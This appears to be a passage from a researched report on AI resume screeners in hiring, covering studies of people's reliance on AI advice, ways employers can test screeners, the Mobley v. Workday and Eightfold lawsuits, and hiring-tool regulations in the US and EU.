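A tutorial can teach people that the tool makes mistakes, that they make mistakes themselves, or both. In the study by He and colleagues, participants solved logic problems with AI advice in sets of six, four and six. For the middle set, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw the right answers and, when they had made a mistake, an explanation of why their choice was wrong. The advice was wrong on two of these four.

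The tutorial had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy in the last six problems. Among the 50 people who took it after overestimating their first score, accuracy rose from 46% to 51%. They also became better at following right advice and resisting wrong advice, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Among the 37 who took it after underestimating theirs, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

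He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made underestimators feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is chance. The researchers sorted people by comparing their guessed score on the first six problems with their real score. Someone who got lucky on those problems was more likely to count as an underestimator, and would tend to do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. The opposite is true of unlucky people, so the apparent benefit to overestimators may also be partly chance.

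*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more demanding exercise with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants in three of the four groups looked for errors in the AI's advice on eight reviews, corrected the words it had highlighted as signs of a fake, and then learned what they had missed. The fourth group judged the same reviews without this exercise.

After the exercise, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time instead of 38%. The researchers suspect that people lost faith in the tool because they saw its weaknesses early on. The exercise did make the tool look worse than it was, since its advice was wrong on half of the exercise's eight reviews but only a fifth of the others.

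People's opinion of the tool barely changed, which is a problem for that explanation. They thought it was right on about six reviews in ten both before and after the exercise, but it was right on eight. The changes also didn't differ significantly between the groups, including the group that skipped the exercise. Tiredness could account for some of the decline, as the session took 51 minutes on average. Still, the study provides no evidence that looking for a tool's errors helps people rely on it appropriately.

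AI literacy training may work better when it teaches people where a tool is likely to fail. In research by Chiang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, a short lesson explaining that a model can perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of data reduced overreliance on the model for such data. A similar lesson could help recruiters if their employer knew, for example, that its screener often misread foreign qualifications. The evidence is weaker for general exercises, such as the implicit association test that some participants took before shortlisting.

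Shaw and Nave's combination of small bonuses and immediate feedback produced the clearest improvement in how people relied on a chatbot, but people with the chatbot were no more accurate than people working alone under the same conditions. Recruiters can't get such feedback, at least for the applicants they reject.

### Telling people to be sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a simple warning at Paderborn University in Germany. The 131 participants classified 216 images, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was usually about 90% accurate, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% in the middle of the session.

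The researchers told all participants that the AI generally did well but could make mistakes. They also told some to stay cautious, trust their intuition when it suggested a possible error, and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

The paper concludes that telling people to be sceptical made their performance worse. It measures performance with a sensitivity score, which is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two categories apart. Advice raised the average score by 0.89 without the instruction and by 0.85 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for cases where the advice was right, because there people told to be sceptical gained about 0.13 less. When the advice was wrong, the instruction did not clearly protect them.

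The instruction also didn't change how often people followed the advice overall. Its effect varied between versions of the experiment, and it seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory but harm those who did so online. A general call for scepticism therefore probably does little good, and it may make people benefit less from correct advice. Warnings about biased writing aids also had little effect in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues.

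The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested did better, perhaps because it appeared beside each piece of advice and not just at the start. But each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

### Giving people specific oversight duties

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing human oversight into three layers to catch problems that no single application reveals. In the first, people check and correct individual outputs. In the second, people look for problems across many outputs and can have the system changed. In the third, compliance staff make sure the organisation follows laws and contracts.

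Their hiring example is a tool that transcribes video interviews and then rates the applicants. An accent or poor sound may lead it to rate someone unfairly. The person in the first layer checks the sound quality and the transcription errors, and ignores the rating if necessary. The second layer tracks whether ratings shift for particular groups of applicants and can stop the tool. The third decides whether reported problems are fairness issues and suggests solutions.

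When Gaube and colleagues listed who would do what in this example, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Employers could find such gaps before they start using a tool. But the example is a planning exercise, so it doesn't show that the framework leads to fewer bad decisions.

### Testing a screener before using it

Before buying a screener, an employer can run it on past applications, which should be ones the vendor has never had access to. The employer should compare the scores with how well people did the job, not with who was hired, because a screener that copies the recruiters' habits would look accurate when compared with their hiring decisions. The employer can also test for some of the faults described earlier by submitting the same resume twice, changing its layout, or removing a required qualification to see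 whether the score falls.

The employer also needs to know how accurate its recruiters are. It can have them judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, then ask a separate panel to study those applications more thoroughly and decide which applicants are suitable. The panel can make mistakes too, so its members should see neither the scores nor the recruiters' decisions.

A sample of 100 resumes can be too small for such a test. In the earlier example of that size, the screener was right in 24 of the 38 disagreements and the recruiter in 14. If both were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 14% of the time. With 300 resumes and the same proportions, the split would be 72 to 42, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would fall below 1%.

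After adopting the tool, the employer can keep hiding the scores for a random sample of applications. If recruiters agree with the screener much more often when they can see its scores, the scores are influencing their decisions. Whether that influence is good depends on how often the screener is right when recruiters disagree with it, which the panel can estimate.

Li and colleagues' study of a large American firm provides some field evidence for testing algorithms on past applications. It showed that real records can reveal differences between algorithms and recruiters, but it didn't test whether employers that run such tests make better hires. Support for hiding scores from recruiters comes mostly from laboratory experiments and statistical reasoning.

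### Checking the applicants it rejects

The most direct way for an employer to find out whether a screener rejects good applicants is to interview a random sample of the applicants it rejected. They get the same interview as everyone else, and the interviewers shouldn't know whom the screener rejected, since that could affect their judgement.

If the employer samples 50 rejected applicants and finds five suitable, its best estimate is that 10% of all rejected applicants are suitable, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

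| Rejected applicants sampled | Found suitable | 95% range for the share who are suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% to 7% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 6% to 17% |
| 200 | 20 | 7% to 15% |

Even if only a low percentage of rejected applicants were suitable, the screener may have missed many people. If it rejected 360 people and 10% were suitable, it would have missed 36, with a range of about 16 to 77. A shortlist of 40 with 30 suitable people would then contain fewer good applicants than the rejections. The screener would still be useful, since 75% of the people it passed would be suitable, but the employer might decide to lower the cut-off.

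The sample of rejected applicants has to be random. If recruiters choose the ones who look most promising, they will probably overestimate how many of the rejected applicants were suitable. To learn how the screener treats a small group of applicants, the employer would have to sample extra people from that group.

Fifty extra interviews are a lot for one vacancy. An employer with many similar vacancies can combine small samples over several months, as long as the vendor doesn't change the screener during that time. The employer can calculate how precise the estimate will be, but field evidence is lacking on whether employers that run such checks hire better people or reject fewer good ones. An interview is also only a substitute for seeing someone work, so to learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, the employer has to hire some of them.

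## Who must show that a tool works, and who is liable when it does not?

Employers generally have no legal duty to interview the applicants a screener rejects, or to show that its scores predict who will do the job well. In the United States, a rejected applicant usually can't sue just because the screener was wrong about her. She needs to argue that the rejection was discriminatory, or that someone broke the rules on collecting and sharing information about her. The main lawsuits and laws on hiring tools therefore concern discrimination and disclosure much more than accuracy.

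### How each party can point to the others

The maker of a screener can argue that the employer chose the settings and made the decision. The employer can reply that it bought a product the maker claimed to have tested, and that it couldn't inspect the model. The recruiter who followed the score was using the software her employer gave her.

American discrimination law generally does not hold recruiters personally liable. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable under the main federal laws on race, sex and age discrimination at work. It reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct its staff. By contrast, judges have fined individual lawyers for submitting AI-written citations without checking them.

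The employer remains responsible for a tool it didn't build. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employment lawyers and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, expect employers to check vendors' tools for bias.

The vendor's liability is less settled, because it doesn't employ the applicant and usually doesn't make the final decision. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin considered a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't reach the vendor, apparently nobody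 would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The gap is narrower than the example suggests, because American law also recognises "disparate impact". A practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to do so. Rejected applicants could therefore still sue the employers, but they would have to sue each one separately, and each might know very little about the tool.

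### Mobley v. Workday

Lin's example came from a lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023 by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another was at a company where he already had a contract job requiring much the same qualifications.

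Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday could be liable as an employment agency, as an indirect employer, or as an agent of the employers that use its software. Lin rejected the employment agency theory because the complaint did not show that Workday finds workers for employers. She let the case proceed on the agent theory, under which a company can be liable if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. It made no difference to her whether a person or software performed that function. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, The Spokesman-Review reports.

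The agent theory does not make a vendor such as Workday liable when its software only applies criteria that the employer chose. Similarly, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable. A vendor's legal risk therefore grows with how much its software contributes to the judgement. A simple filter for a required licence carries much less risk than a model that determines what makes a good applicant.

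Workday argued that its customers control hiring and that it doesn't "recommend" applicants. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin noted that the company's website advertised "job recommendations" and that one tool rated applicants' skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match. She reasoned that a tool can take part in a decision even if it can't reject anyone by itself.

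The only legal effect of that order, issued in May 2025, was to let Mobley's lawyers invite other people to join the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied since September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. At this stage, Mobley only had to plausibly allege that these people were in a similar position. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. This figure includes applications that no AI assessed, so it doesn't show how many people the tools affected.

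On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed the plaintiffs to add claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct in California, even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. Its liability doesn't depend on whether the employer is liable too. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave. She removed a claim about Asian American applicants and a new argument about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them. Lin had not yet decided whether the other claims could proceed as a class action, although ITPro described the ruling as the go-ahead for one.

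In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have ruled that only existing employees can bring such claims, so the age claim could still fail for a reason unrelated to how the software works.

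### The evidence so far

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent everyone affected. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports their expert's claim that the gap in rejection rates between Black applicants and others was more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and that the figure for women was more than 15.

These figures measure how unlikely a gap is to be due to chance, not how large it is. If a million people in each of two groups applied, rejection rates of 80% and 81% would be about 18 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 people in each group, the rates would have to be about 30% and 70% to produce the same figure. Such a result can rule out chance, but it leaves open whether the software, the employers or differences between applicants caused the gap.

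The plaintiffs also point to rejections that arrived quickly, at night or at weekends. The timing suggests that software sent them, but not that AI made the decisions. An employer can set up a question such as "Do you have a driving licence?" and have the software reject everyone who answers no. Under Lin's spreadsheet comparison, Workday would not be liable for those rejections.

Workday filed its reply on 10 November. It argues that the case combines three different features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The first compares a resume's skills with a job post, the second measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Two companies built the features using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions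 de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that Workday says most of its customers never used the first feature.

The company also asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

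That comparison weakens any inference from one person's long run of rejections, since people evidently had similar runs without the AI, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect. Most applications for most jobs fail, so a feature could make rejection noticeably more likely for older applicants without changing what a typical applicant sees. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at employers with the features on and off. This would require applicants' ages or a substitute such as graduation year.

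Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

Outsiders may learn little about the tools in the meantime. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes a ruling that limited what Workday must disclose about its bias testing. The court did order Workday to hand over workforce data it had prepared for the government.

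### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a score

Applicants rarely know whether software scored them, which may be one reason few have sued. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to change that. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software for large employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a related California law.

National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' argument against Eightfold. The company allegedly gathers information about applicants from outside sources, some of it wrong or incomplete, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. The plaintiffs say this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau or background-check firm, and makes each score a consumer report. They don't have to prove discrimination, or even that their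 scores were too low.

If they are right, employers have duties too. An employer that uses a consumer report must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and time to respond. Employers already do this for background checks, usually after a conditional job offer. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* points out that the same duties would then apply to a score that ends an application weeks earlier. An employer whose screener rejects 360 of 400 applicants would have to send 360 copies, and couldn't pass that duty on to the vendor by contract.

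A company is a reporting agency under the law only if it gathers information in order to supply reports to others, and Eightfold could argue that it doesn't. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* defends a version of this view, arguing that a company that sells database software doesn't become a credit bureau just because its customers store personal data in it. The article would therefore leave new rules for AI vendors to legislators.

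The comparison works well for a tool that only processes what applicants send to an employer, but much less well for one that adds information from elsewhere and produces its own prediction, as the plaintiffs allege Eightfold's tool does. The outcome may therefore depend on facts about Eightfold's data that no court has yet established. As of early October 2026, the judge had not ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case.

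A right to see and dispute a report would expose factual errors better than wrong scores. An applicant could notice that a parser had dropped one of her jobs, or that the tool had confused her with someone else. But if everything in the file is correct and the score is 2 out of 5, she has no way to show that it should be a 4. Neither she nor the employer would learn whether people who score 4 do better work than people who score 2.

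### What hiring-tool laws make employers and vendors reveal

The best-known testing law is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, which requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools every year. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects, or that score above the median, and divides it by the share for the most successful group to get an "impact ratio". The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, the law sets no minimum ratio, and nobody has to measure whether the tool selects good applicants.

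Few employers seem to have published audits. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had students search the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, for example as giving the score more weight than any other factor. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have enough say to exempt its tool, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

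Official enforcement has not resolved this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had found one apparent violation among the 32 companies it checked, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations if applicants don't know that a tool assessed them.

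The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of reliability. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Makers of this software will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

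The Act also names automation bias, requiring makers to design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. Awareness alone may achieve little, because general warnings have worked poorly in experiments. The accuracy requirement could matter more, but "accuracy" has several possible meanings. A maker might report how often its screener agrees with experienced recruiters rather than how well the people it picks do the job. Makers of hiring tools can also assess their own compliance without an outside body.

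American states have mostly chosen lighter duties. The table compares them with New York City's and the EU's.

| Place | Main duties for hiring tools | What they reveal about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly bias audit with published results | Nothing |
| European Union, from December 2027 | Makers test and document tools, employers oversee them | The maker's stated accuracy |
| California | Employers keep records for four years, and courts can consider whether they tested for bias | Nothing directly, but the records could help researchers or courts |
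| Illinois | Employers tell people they use AI and must not use it in ways that have a discriminatory effect | Nothing |

From January 2027, California's privacy rules will add duties for employers whose software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions. These duties include telling applicants about the software and, on request, explaining how it reached its result. Unlike New York City, California specifies what a human reviewer must do for the employer to avoid these duties. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other information and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves whatever the tool suggests would not meet these requirements, though an outsider would struggle to prove that the recruiter was doing so.

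Colorado went furthest in regulating these tools, but its 2024 law was replaced before anyone enforced it. The law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, assess the risks and notify applicants. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and a judge suspended enforcement. In May the state passed a replacement with more limited duties, and in August it began writing the detailed rules.

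### Testing for equal outcomes and testing for accuracy

A tool can pass a bias audit and fail a test of predictive validity, or the reverse. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for several jobs, and 60 of the 400 would do the work well. One employer draws 40 names at random, with equal numbers of men and women. Another uses a screener that is good at identifying applicants who would do the work well but passes more men than women.

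| | Random draw | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| Men passed | 20 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Women passed | 20 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
| Impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Passed applicants who would do well | about 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The random draw gets a perfect audit result although it is useless for finding good workers. The screener finds five times as many good workers, but its impact ratio is below 0.8, which American regulators have long treated as a rough warning sign of discrimination.

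Even a screener with a good validity score can miss more good applicants from one group than from another. Suppose that 30 of the good applicants are men and 30 are women, and that the screener passes 18 of those men and 12 of those women. It then misses 12 good men and 18 good women. Detecting this requires evidence of how well people in each group would do the job, because neither the audit ratio nor overall accuracy is enough on its own.

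American law only sometimes requires an employer to show that a hiring tool works. If someone shows that a practice has a disparate impact by race or sex, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer's burden is lighter in age cases. An employer that expects a lawsuit over unequal results therefore has a reason to study its screener's validity, but one whose screener works equally badly for every group may never have to show that it works.

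Similarly, under false advertising law, the FTC could act against Workado because the company had advertised a specific accuracy figure. If a vendor promises only to "save recruiters time," the FTC has no such figure to challenge.

### The case for lighter rules

Opponents of these laws argue that differences between states' definitions and notices raise employers' costs. In its suit against Colorado, xAI also argued that requiring AI systems to avoid unequal effects on protected groups compels speech and builds the state's ideology into private products. Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on that argument. The federal government has also retreated from disparate impact. President Trump issued an executive order against the theory in 2025, and the EEOC deleted its guidance on assessing AI tools for disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward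 as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims.

There are better reasons to be cautious about regulating these tools. Human recruiters are inconsistent, sometimes biased and rarely audited, so rules that apply only to software could push employers back to a worse method. Testing can also be risky for the company that does it, because a plaintiff may later use the results, so a vendor might choose not to test. An employer with a few vacancies a year can't run a useful validity study because too few people apply.

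These points count against some duties more than others. A small employer can't measure validity, but a vendor with thousands of customers could measure it for common jobs and report the results by type of employer. Lawmakers could make companies less afraid of testing by giving honest tests some legal protection. Discrimination law already applies to human recruiters, so applying it to software doesn't create a new standard.

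The argument for leaving the matter to the market is less convincing, because employers can't easily tell a good screener from a bad one, and the applicants who bear most of the harm from errors don't choose the product. But New York City's experience is a warning to both sides. Its law is light enough that many employers can decide it doesn't apply to them, and even if they all complied fully, recruiters would not learn how often their screeners are right.
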